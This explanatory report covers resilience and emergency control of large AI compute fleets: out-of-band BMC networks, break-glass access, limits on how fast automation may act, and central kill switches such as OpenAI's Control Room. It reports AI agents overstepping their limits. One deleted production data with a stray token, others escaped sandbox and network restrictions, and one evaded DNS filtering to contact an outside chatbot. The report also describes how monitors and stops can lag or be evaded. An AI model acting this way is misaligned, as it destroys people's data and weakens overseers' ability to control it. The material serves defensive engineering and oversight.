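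Facebook's DNS servers were at smaller sites around the world and announced their routes to the rest of the internet through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). If a DNS server could not reach Facebook's data centres, it withdrew its announcement, on the assumption that its own connection was faulty. This rule is sensible when one site has a problem, because users go to another, but with the whole backbone down, every site withdrew at once. Kubernetes guards against the equivalent situation by evicting nothing when all its nodes seem unreachable, but Facebook's DNS servers apparently had no such safeguard.

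The DNS servers were still running, but nobody could reach them. Outside measurements by ThousandEyes support Facebook's account of the order of events, because errors appeared worldwide before DNS failed and continued for some time after it returned.

Engineers could not reach the data centres remotely because the network was down, and the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools they normally used to investigate outages. Facebook's out-of-band network was down too, and the company has not explained why. It had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. Once inside, they found the routers hard to modify because Facebook had designed them to resist tampering.

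Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and switching everything back on at once after the backbone was restored could have overloaded electrical equipment and caches. Facebook had practised this kind of recovery in its "storm" drills, which take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, and it brought the load back gradually without another major failure. It had never practised losing the whole backbone. Power swings could be larger at an AI site, because a synchronous job starts drawing power on all its accelerators together, and the computing equipment at Meta's Prometheus cluster alone uses several hundred megawatts.

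| | AWS, December 2021 | Facebook, October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | Devices connecting two networks | The backbone connecting all data centres |
| What engineers lost | Live monitoring and fast deployment | Remote access, many internal tools and the out-of-band network |
| What they could still use | Logs and slower changes | Physical access |
| Length | Nearly seven hours | About six hours |

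Santosh Janardhan, who ran Facebook's infrastructure and wrote its account of the outage, argued that strong everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. He is probably right, but security and fast recovery conflict less than he implies. Part of the delay came from activating secure access procedures during the outage. An operator can rehearse those procedures and approve a few people for them in advance without making the routers any easier to tamper with.

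### The out-of-band network in an AI cluster

Out-of-band control in an AI cluster relies mainly on baseboard management controllers (BMCs). If a server loses its network connection, an engineer can log in through the BMC's console and correct the settings. Switches and storage systems have management ports for similar purposes.

NVIDIA's DGX SuperPOD, a reference design for AI clusters, shows how these ports are connected. The version described in NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* has up to 576 servers with eight GPUs each, or 4,608 GPUs. One network carries traffic between GPUs, another carries storage traffic, and an Ethernet network with two segments carries everything else. The in-band segment connects Slurm, Kubernetes and the machines that users log in to. The out-of-band segment, which ordinary users cannot access, connects the management ports of every device, including the BMCs, switches,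 storage and rack power units.

The two segments share physical equipment. The out-of-band segment has its own type of switch near the servers, but its traffic then joins the shared Ethernet network, where software labels keep it separate. This arrangement should survive a failed scheduler, a bad node image or a fault in the GPU network. However, a bad configuration of the shared switches could cut off both segments and leave engineers unable to reach the switches they need to repair. The segments also share management software, since NVIDIA's *BCM Networking Setup* has administrators define the BMC network in the same cluster management program as the ordinary networks.

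The US National Security Agency's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) calls a physically separate management network the most secure option, but an expensive one because it needs its own devices, cables and servers. Software separation costs less but is less secure. The SuperPOD design already includes much of the extra cost of physical separation. Each server has three BMC connections, one for the server itself and one for each of its two network processors, and all 1,728 in the full cluster run to dedicated switches. Full separation would mainly require another layer of switches above these and a separate line out of the building, which would probably cost little compared with the cluster's 4,608 GPUs.

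The NSA also warns against sharing login and logging services between the management network and the ordinary one, because an intruder who compromises a shared login server can cross from one to the other. Separate login services would keep engineers from losing access to the BMCs when the company's main identity service fails, which is when they may need the BMCs to repair it.

Companies that rent their machines usually have no access to the BMCs, which belong to the cloud provider. The GPU servers that lost their network routes at OpenAI in June 2025 were rented virtual machines, so OpenAI's engineers would have needed a console service from the provider to log in. A tenant should find out before an outage whether its provider offers one, and whether it works when the tenant's network is down.

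Repairing servers by hand through their consoles is also too slow for a large fault. If 1,000 servers each need ten minutes of typing, 20 engineers will take more than eight hours. The operator needs a program that can send one small repair to many consoles at once. Such a program can affect as many servers as the tools that cause fleet-wide outages, so it needs a speed limit and a trial on a few servers first.

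### Break-glass access

BMCs are of little use when the servers are healthy but engineers can't get past a login or an overloaded API server. For these cases, operators set up break-glass access, named after the glass over a fire alarm. It gives engineers extra permissions when the usual route fails, and they normally leave it unused.

Cloudflare found its own emergency access inadequate during two outages in late 2025. The first, on 18 November, lasted about two hours and ten minutes. The second, on 5 December, affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that in both cases its security systems kept staff from the tools they needed, and that circular dependencies between internal systems slowed the repair. Customers faced a circular dependency too, because the login page for Cloudflare's dashboard used Turnstile, the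 company's test for telling people from bots. When Turnstile failed in November, customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings to work around the outage.

At that time, only a few people could use Cloudflare's emergency routes, which gave access to a small number of tools. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built backup authorisation routes for 18 important services.

An AI operator's emergency accounts should be outside the main identity service. Each person should have a separate one, so that the log shows who used it. The credentials have to work offline. For example, each site can keep hardware keys in a safe, along with a printed list of server addresses in case DNS is down. Meta has been changing many of its tools to accept IP addresses for this reason. Every container at Meta must have a certificate from a trusted issuer, so the issuing service has to come back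 early in any recovery. An emergency certificate can expire in the safe without anyone noticing, unless staff test it at intervals shorter than its lifetime.

The operator must also reserve some of the API servers' capacity for emergency accounts. Suppose an API server can work on 500 requests at once and reserves 20 places. If 5,000 nodes send resource-intensive requests, they can fill only 480 places, and an engineer's command to delete the faulty program still gets through. But the reserved places are lost if the requests use up the server's memory and crash it, so the operator also needs a network rule, prepared in advance, that blocks everyone except the emergency accounts' computers. After its December 2024 outage, OpenAI promised access to its API servers "in any circumstances", which would require something like both measures.

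Every use of an emergency account should alert the security team immediately, and staff should review what was done and replace the credentials afterwards. The emergency access tool must keep working when the logging service is down, or it will depend on a system it may be needed to repair. It can write its log to a small server on the management network and copy the records to the main system later.

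### How many people should have emergency access

Giving emergency credentials to more people makes it more likely that someone is available at 3 am, but it also gives an intruder more accounts to steal. Suppose each holder has a 50% chance of responding within ten minutes, and an intruder has a 2% chance each year of stealing any given holder's credentials. The table compares a rule that lets one holder act alone with a rule that requires two.

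| Holders | One can act: someone responds | One can act: intruder gets in during a year | Two must agree: enough respond | Two must agree: intruder gets in during a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 5.9% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97% | 9.6% | 81% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 18% | 99% | 1.6% |

Ten key holders under a two-person rule are slightly more likely to respond in time than five who can act alone, and an intruder is about six times less likely to get in. This result depends on the holders being independent of one another, so it would not apply if they all slept in the same time zone or kept their keys in the same place.

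### Drills

Major outages are rare, so engineers seldom use emergency tools and may not remember how to use them under pressure. After the scheduler incident, Lopreiato and colleagues made recovery drills mandatory for their team. Cloudflare held a drill on 7 April 2026 with more than 200 people. OpenAI planned regular drills after its June 2025 outage.

Meta has cut the power to entire regions without preparing them first. Meta (2026) explains that restarting a region, which is 50 to 60 times as large as the groups of machines it usually tests, exposes circular dependencies that never matter in normal operation. The services that make up its cluster manager may need each other to start. Meta uses BellJar to look for these dependencies and keeps a recovery kit that can force the cluster manager to start.

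The drills also showed that the signal telling services to shut down when power fails reached the cluster manager's own services, which stopped before they could finish shutting down the others. Meta now lets the cluster manager's services ignore the signal. The company tested first on regions not yet in use and copies of real ones, then on small live regions, and finally on large ones with AI workloads. Few operators could switch off a whole region, but most could run the same test on one cell.

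### A fleet-wide route below the operating system

The main objection to out-of-band control is that an intruder who gains access to it has the same control as the engineers. Baseboard management controllers (BMCs) also work below the operating system, where most security software cannot detect an intruder. NSA (2023), announcing guidance written with CISA, warned that attackers could use BMCs to disable a server's security features, alter data on its disks and spread disruptive commands across a network.

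In June 2025 CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, the BMC software that many server manufacturers use. It let an attacker on the network gain full control of a BMC without a password. The security company Eclypsium had disclosed the flaw in March, and its *A Historic First* says the flaw was the first in a BMC to join CISA's list of those known to be under attack. NIST's record of the flaw, *CVE-2024-54085*, gives federal agencies until 16 July to apply the fix or stop using the product.

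Eclypsium, which sells protection for such devices, warns that an attacker could force thousands of servers to restart endlessly until staff visited each one, or could permanently damage hardware. CISA (2025) listed the flaw because of evidence that attackers were exploiting it, but did not identify any victims or describe the damage. The listing shows that attackers use BMCs, but not that anyone has shut down a large cluster through them.

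In 2026 the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs on the public internet. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that about two-thirds gave out a password hash before login, and that roughly a third of those passwords were weak or predictable enough to recover. The weakness is in IPMI, an old standard for controlling BMCs, and The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports that no patch exists. Some of the exposed servers belonged to GPU rental companies and still had their factory passwords.

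Large AI developers presumably keep their BMCs off the internet, but that is not enough. In August 2026 the security researcher HD Moore presented 123 BMC flaws affecting eight manufacturers. Kerner's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that these flaws raised the share of BMCs on internal networks that an intruder could enter without cracking a password from about 12% to roughly a third. The estimate is based on customers of Moore's own company, runZero. Several manufacturers build on the open-source OpenBMC software, so one flaw can affect many products, including some of NVIDIA's. Cells whose servers run the same BMC software also share its flaws, no matter how well the operator has separated them otherwise.

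Attackers also target the programs that manage BMCs in bulk. HPE OneView, for example, controls servers and their firmware from one screen. In December 2025, HPE fixed a flaw that let an intruder take over OneView without logging in. About three weeks later, Help Net Security's *Recently fixed HPE OneView flaw is being exploited (CVE-2025-37164)* (2026) reported that CISA had confirmed attacks using the flaw.

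Operators could not run 10,000 servers without BMCs, so this emergency route needs at least as much protection as the scheduler's administrator accounts. The 2023 guidance, summarised in Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, recommends replacing factory passwords, giving each administrator a separate account where the BMC supports it, putting BMCs on their own network segment, and checking for updates every month or quarter. CISA's *BOD 23-02* orders federal agencies to take management interfaces off the internet or put strict access controls in front of them within 14 days of finding them.

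### What the protections cost in speed

An operator can give each cell a separate management network, with no route from one to another. In a fleet of 20 equal cells, an intruder who breaks into one network can reach 5% of the servers. Within each network, BMCs should accept commands only from a few management computers and never from each other. This separation slows the response to a fleet-wide fault, because engineers have to connect to each cell separately. If each connection takes five minutes, one person needs 100 minutes to reach all 20 cells, and five people need 20 minutes.

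Tenants of GPU clouds depend on the provider to divide the management network. Express Computer's *A 20-year-old flaw just exposed thousands of data centers* points out that customers who rent whole servers may still share that network with other customers, so a tenant should ask how the provider divides it.

Separate passwords limit the damage further. Techzine quotes Lava's researchers as saying that a stolen BMC login often works on other devices in the same environment. If 10,000 servers at five equal sites share one password, a thief who learns that password can control them all. Giving each server its own password limits the thief to one server, but the operator then has to store 10,000 passwords, and a thief who breaks into a central store can again control every server. A separate store at each site limits the loss to 2,000 servers. Each store also needs an offline copy, and staff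 must replace the passwords after every emergency in which someone opened it, which can take hours.

Two-person approval for large BMC actions also reduces the risk, but the approval program must not depend on the cluster under repair, or nobody will be able to approve anything. A small program on the management network could check the approvers' hardware-key signatures. The BMCs must accept commands only from this program, or an intruder with their passwords could bypass it.

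A ten-minute wait for the second person adds less than 3% to an outage as long as Facebook's. The wait matters more when a cooling failure is overheating a building and someone has to switch off thousands of servers at once. Operators can leave that shutdown to staff in the building and to local equipment that cuts power when the temperature passes a limit.

Staff on site are also the last resort if both the ordinary network and the management network fail. Most of an AI fleet is in a few large buildings, so an operator can keep people there at all hours who are cleared to enter the network rooms and who have console cables and the printed addresses and sealed credentials for the core switches. A drill should start at the front gate, because Facebook's engineers lost some of their time there.

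## Automated operators and fleet-wide stops

Software does much of the daily work on a large fleet, and it makes changes faster than anyone can review them. A program with permission to restart, reinstall or delete machines has the same blast radius as a human administrator with that permission. Engineers can read conventional automation's fixed instructions in advance to see what it might do, but they can't predict an AI agent's commands from the task they assigned, because a language model chooses each one.

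### How much of the work agents do

OpenAI's agents already help run its training clusters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing the code that serves models. Across all research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they succeeded at 46% in October, up from 23% in March. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also reports a 43% success rate for building research infrastructure.

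Agents do best at monitoring, which does the least harm when it goes wrong because it mostly means reading data, whereas launching a run changes the state of the cluster. But they still fail at about one monitoring task in five, which becomes dangerous if their readings trigger automatic repairs. The figures are OpenAI's own estimates and don't cover what the failed attempts did to the machines.

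OpenAI said in a September report that its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of their own. Staff who spent all their time reviewing would have to check the work more than three times as fast as the agents produced it. People stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. People also still decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. But one team stopped holding troubleshooting sessions for researchers after attendance fell, because colleagues now take many of those problems to agents.

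### Agents with administrator rights

In December 2025 AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, failed in one region for 13 hours. The Financial Times linked the failure to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) reports that Kiro normally needs two people's approval before it pushes a change. In this case it had its operator's permissions, and a human error had made them wider than expected.

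Amazon denied that its Kiro AI coding tool caused an AWS outage and blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* (2026) reports that AWS called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Employees also told the Financial Times about a second outage involving another Amazon agent, a claim Amazon says is entirely false.

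The two accounts of the Cost Explorer failure are compatible, since the role made the deletion possible and the agent chose the command that caused it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. Its remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, would help against both causes.

A deletion in April 2026 did more harm. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports founder Jer Crane's account. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a mismatched credential. It then used an API token (a password for programs) to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

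Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the token had a limited purpose but broad permissions, and that the newest remaining restore point was months old. Railway later recovered the data. Crane published the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what led to a command, much weaker than the permissions and the missing confirmation step.

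Agents sometimes use access that nobody gave them, and not always through a stray token. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes how agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure, got around their internet restrictions and accessed systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In October, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

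People can also be too quick to suspect AI agents when systems fail. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* reports that Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause of its outage on 12 November 2026. The head of the US aviation regulator found no sign of AI in the telecommunications failure that stopped flight departures nationwide the next day.

### Identity and permissions

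Each agent needs its own account. If an agent borrows an engineer's account, it is hard to tell from the log which of them issued a command, and the operator can't cancel the agent's access without locking out the engineer. If 20 agents share one account, a fault in one means stopping all 20. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point, quoted by ITPro, also recommends a record of each agent's normal behaviour and a real-time log of its actions.

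Least privilege matters more for an agent than for a script. A script usually stops with an error when a system rejects its password, but an agent may look for another way in, as the one at PocketOS did. An agent's permissions therefore include those of every credential it can read, whether in a file, a settings page or an old message. Techzine concludes that safety rules written into prompts are not enforceable controls, so the API server or storage system has to refuse unsafe requests.

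OpenAI now contains its research agents in three layers, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to break out. This testing should find weaknesses that a static list of permissions would miss, but only those the current models can find.

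### A cap on changes

A velocity limit on automation caps how many nodes it can change in a given time. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 nodes, the cap is 1% every 10 minutes, and an agent starts reinstalling healthy nodes. Monitoring detects the fault after 20 minutes, and engineers stop the agent at once. At 100 nodes every 10 minutes, the agent harms about 200, or 2% of the cluster. Without a cap, an agent working at the rate reported for the Stryker attack, 440 devices a minute, would harm 8,800 nodes in the same time.

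The number of machines harmed is roughly

harmed = *N* × *r* × *T*

where *N* is the number of nodes, *r* is the share that automation may change per minute, and *T* is the time until someone stops it. Halving the detection time therefore helps as much as halving the cap, and it doesn't slow legitimate work. Under this cap, an ordinary update of all 10,000 nodes takes 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. A fault that stays hidden for that long still reaches every node.

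A cap on changes has to cover all automation combined. If each of 50 agents has its own 1% allowance, together they can change 5,000 nodes in 10 minutes. If the allowance resets at fixed times, an agent can use one allowance just before the reset and another just after, changing 200 nodes almost at once. A rolling count of the last 10 minutes avoids this.

A cap on nodes also does little to protect synchronous training. If ten jobs use 1,000 nodes each and an agent reinstalls 100 nodes at random, its first batch will almost certainly hit all ten jobs and stop the whole cluster. The cap should therefore also limit how many jobs automation may interrupt, for example to one at a time.

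### Dry runs, deletion protection and approval

In a dry run, a tool lists the changes it would make without making them. A dry run at PocketOS could have shown that the volume held the live database, provided that someone, or another program, checked the list. Such a list can go out of date before the tool acts on it. In the AWS failure of October 2025, the slow program checked that its list of addresses was the newest only once, at the start, and the list was no longer the newest by the time the program acted. A tool should repeat the check immediately before each change and cancel the plan if anything has changed.

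Deletion protection keeps deleted data for a while so that someone can restore it. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, which agents use, deleted volumes immediately. Railway later gave the API the same 48 hours. That may be too short over a weekend, because if an agent deletes a volume at 6 pm on Friday, the data is gone at 6 pm on Sunday, before most staff return.

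Deletion protection takes a lot of storage for training runs, which delete old checkpoints to free space. A run that saves 10 terabytes every 15 minutes would accumulate about 1,900 terabytes in 48 hours. Protecting only one checkpoint every four hours cuts this to 120 terabytes, and the operator risks losing at most about four hours of training.

Reserving human approval for irreversible actions matters even more with agents, because people can't review everything agents do. An agent that issues a command every 10 seconds issues 360 an hour, while a reviewer who spends two minutes on each can check 30. Deletion protection helps by making more actions reversible, so fewer need approval. The system that carries out a deletion must enforce the approval. Kiro's two-person rule apparently didn't apply once the agent was working with its operator's permissions.

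### The argument for one central stop

Cells, caps and divided authority limit how far one action can reach, including a command to stop. If a faulty program, a misbehaving model or an intruder is active in every cell, someone must be able to stop it everywhere at once.

Suppose the 10,000 nodes are in 20 equal cells, and a faulty agent is reinstalling 1% of each cell every 10 minutes. A central switch that stops every cell after 20 minutes limits the loss to 200 nodes. If one engineer instead starts at 20 minutes and stops the cells one by one, taking five minutes each, the last cell stops after two hours and the fleet loses about 725 nodes. The difference is larger with an intruder, who can speed up in the remaining cells. Separate teams could work in parallel, but only if all of them are awake and can reach one another.

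In October 2025, AWS's DNS automation erased the address of its DynamoDB database in one region. AWS responded with a central stop that disabled the automation worldwide, and planned to fix the timing fault and add protections against incorrect address lists before turning it back on. The stop was relatively safe because existing address records keep working when nothing updates them. However, AWS describes the automation as crucial for adding capacity and handling failed hardware, so that work had to be done another way while it was off.

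During that incident, engineers also turned off the load balancers' automatic failover at 9:36 am. They turned it back on at 2:09 pm, after the rest of the system had recovered.

### Stops that engineers can undo

A stop can safely apply to the whole fleet if engineers can undo it. The table sorts common actions by how easy they are to reverse. Draining a node means letting it finish its current work and giving it no more.

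| Action | Effect | Way back | Who should be able to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the scheduler | Running jobs continue, new ones wait | Resume | Any on-call engineer |
| Drain nodes | Capacity falls gradually | Return the nodes to service | Any on-call engineer |
| Disable an automation | Its changes stop and existing settings remain | Turn it on again, slowly | Any on-call engineer |
| Cut off a model's output | Jobs that use the model stall | Authorise them again | On-call engineers and automatic monitors |
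| Power off nodes | Jobs lose work since the last checkpoint | Restart gradually | Two people, except in a fire or cooling failure |
| Wipe nodes | Software and local data disappear | Reinstall, if the images survive | Two people, within a cap |
| Delete checkpoints | Training progress disappears | Restore from a separate backup | Two people, after a waiting period |

Pausing a training run by mistake costs much less than missing an emergency. At $3 per GPU-hour, pausing a run the size of Meta's Llama 3 for an hour wastes about $49,000, while repeating the run after someone deleted every checkpoint would cost about $64 million. Even if only one alarm in 1,000 were real, pausing for an hour at all 1,000 would cost about $49 million, which is less than repeating the run, as long as the pause for the real alarm came in time to prevent the loss.

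An intruder who steals an emergency account can cause an outage if the account can only pause work, but can destroy the fleet if it can also wipe nodes. One person should therefore be able to stop work, but restarting it should take two, so that an intruder with one account can't lift a stop that staff have imposed.

Some pauses are hard to reverse in practice because they also cut engineers off from the systems they need, as Facebook's backbone failure did in 2021. A central stop must leave engineers with access to the tools for restarting, and it must not turn off monitoring or the security log. It should also let the storage credentials that running jobs need continue to renew.

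### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can stop any model workload in its research clusters. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each job receives an ID from Control Room when it starts and sends this ID with every request to a model. Before answering, the software that runs the model checks whether the job is still authorised, and it refuses the request if a monitor or a researcher has stopped the job.

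OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often. A bug in that code therefore can't disable the stop. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* adds that OpenAI continuously searches its clusters for models running without the check.

A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the system caches authorisations to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. The cache probably also lets jobs survive a brief fault in Control Room, so removing the delay could make them more fragile.

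Control Room fails closed, so if it goes down, the models reject every request until it recovers. A fault in one service can therefore halt all of OpenAI's research that uses models. This is the same kind of dependency that took down Google Cloud in June 2025, but OpenAI chose it deliberately. The choice seems reasonable for research, because experiments can wait and an intruder gains nothing by disabling the stop. It would be harder to justify for a service that customers rely on.

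Control Room stops a model's output, but CIOL notes that the job's own process may keep running. If an agent has already started a script that deletes files, the script can continue without the model. Operators also need a way to revoke the job's credentials or shut down its machines.

The decision to stop can take much longer than 35 seconds. In September 2026 an agent in training at OpenAI used a gap in DNS filtering to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. According to Diario TI, the expected automatic stop did not happen, staff were unsure whether to stop the run, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

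OpenAI already had a rule for such cases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that staff should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. If the rule covered the September run, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the model activity it covers.

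Even a stop that works as intended comes too late to prevent some actions. OpenAI warns developers who use its models that its monitoring runs alongside an agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor identifies it. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. OpenAI also tells developers not to retry a stopped workflow automatically, since a retry would restart the agent before anyone had looked at the problem.

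Some engineers want a stop built into the hardware as well. In TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, argues that most safety work is in software and assumes that the hardware beneath it is secure. A hardware switch would still work if a model or an intruder had taken over the software. But it would be another fleet-wide control below the operating system, like the baseboard management controllers, and would need the same protection.

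### Restarting after a stop

On 4 March 2026 OpenAI's API had errors for about half an hour after a pause in some scheduling operations ended. A circuit breaker had stopped these operations, but the programs that assign computing capacity to models kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the circuit breaker released, the scheduler made all the changes at once, which took many copies of the models out of service together. Engineers had to reassign machines by hand, according to OpenAI.

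OpenAI is adding safeguards to keep queued actions from running in large batches after a long pause. An operator could also discard the queue and recalculate the changes from the current state, which removes the outdated ones. The restart should follow the same cap as any other automated change, because engineers under pressure to restore service are likely to release everything at once.

### What company frameworks require

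OpenAI's safety framework deals mainly with pausing development and withholding models, and less with emergency shutdowns. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in areas such as cybersecurity must have adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open entirely new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development.

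The company applied this approach in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it imposed further limits after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. As of 19 August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

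Stopping one model left little hardware idle. In the week after 7 August, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the difference, by OpenAI's count. An operator that can stop one model without stopping the whole cluster loses much less computing time and may act sooner.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. A committee of its foundation's board may oversee these decisions. The company wrote these rules itself and can change them. It says it can also quickly withdraw models already in public use, but Diario TI points out that it has not said how long that takes.
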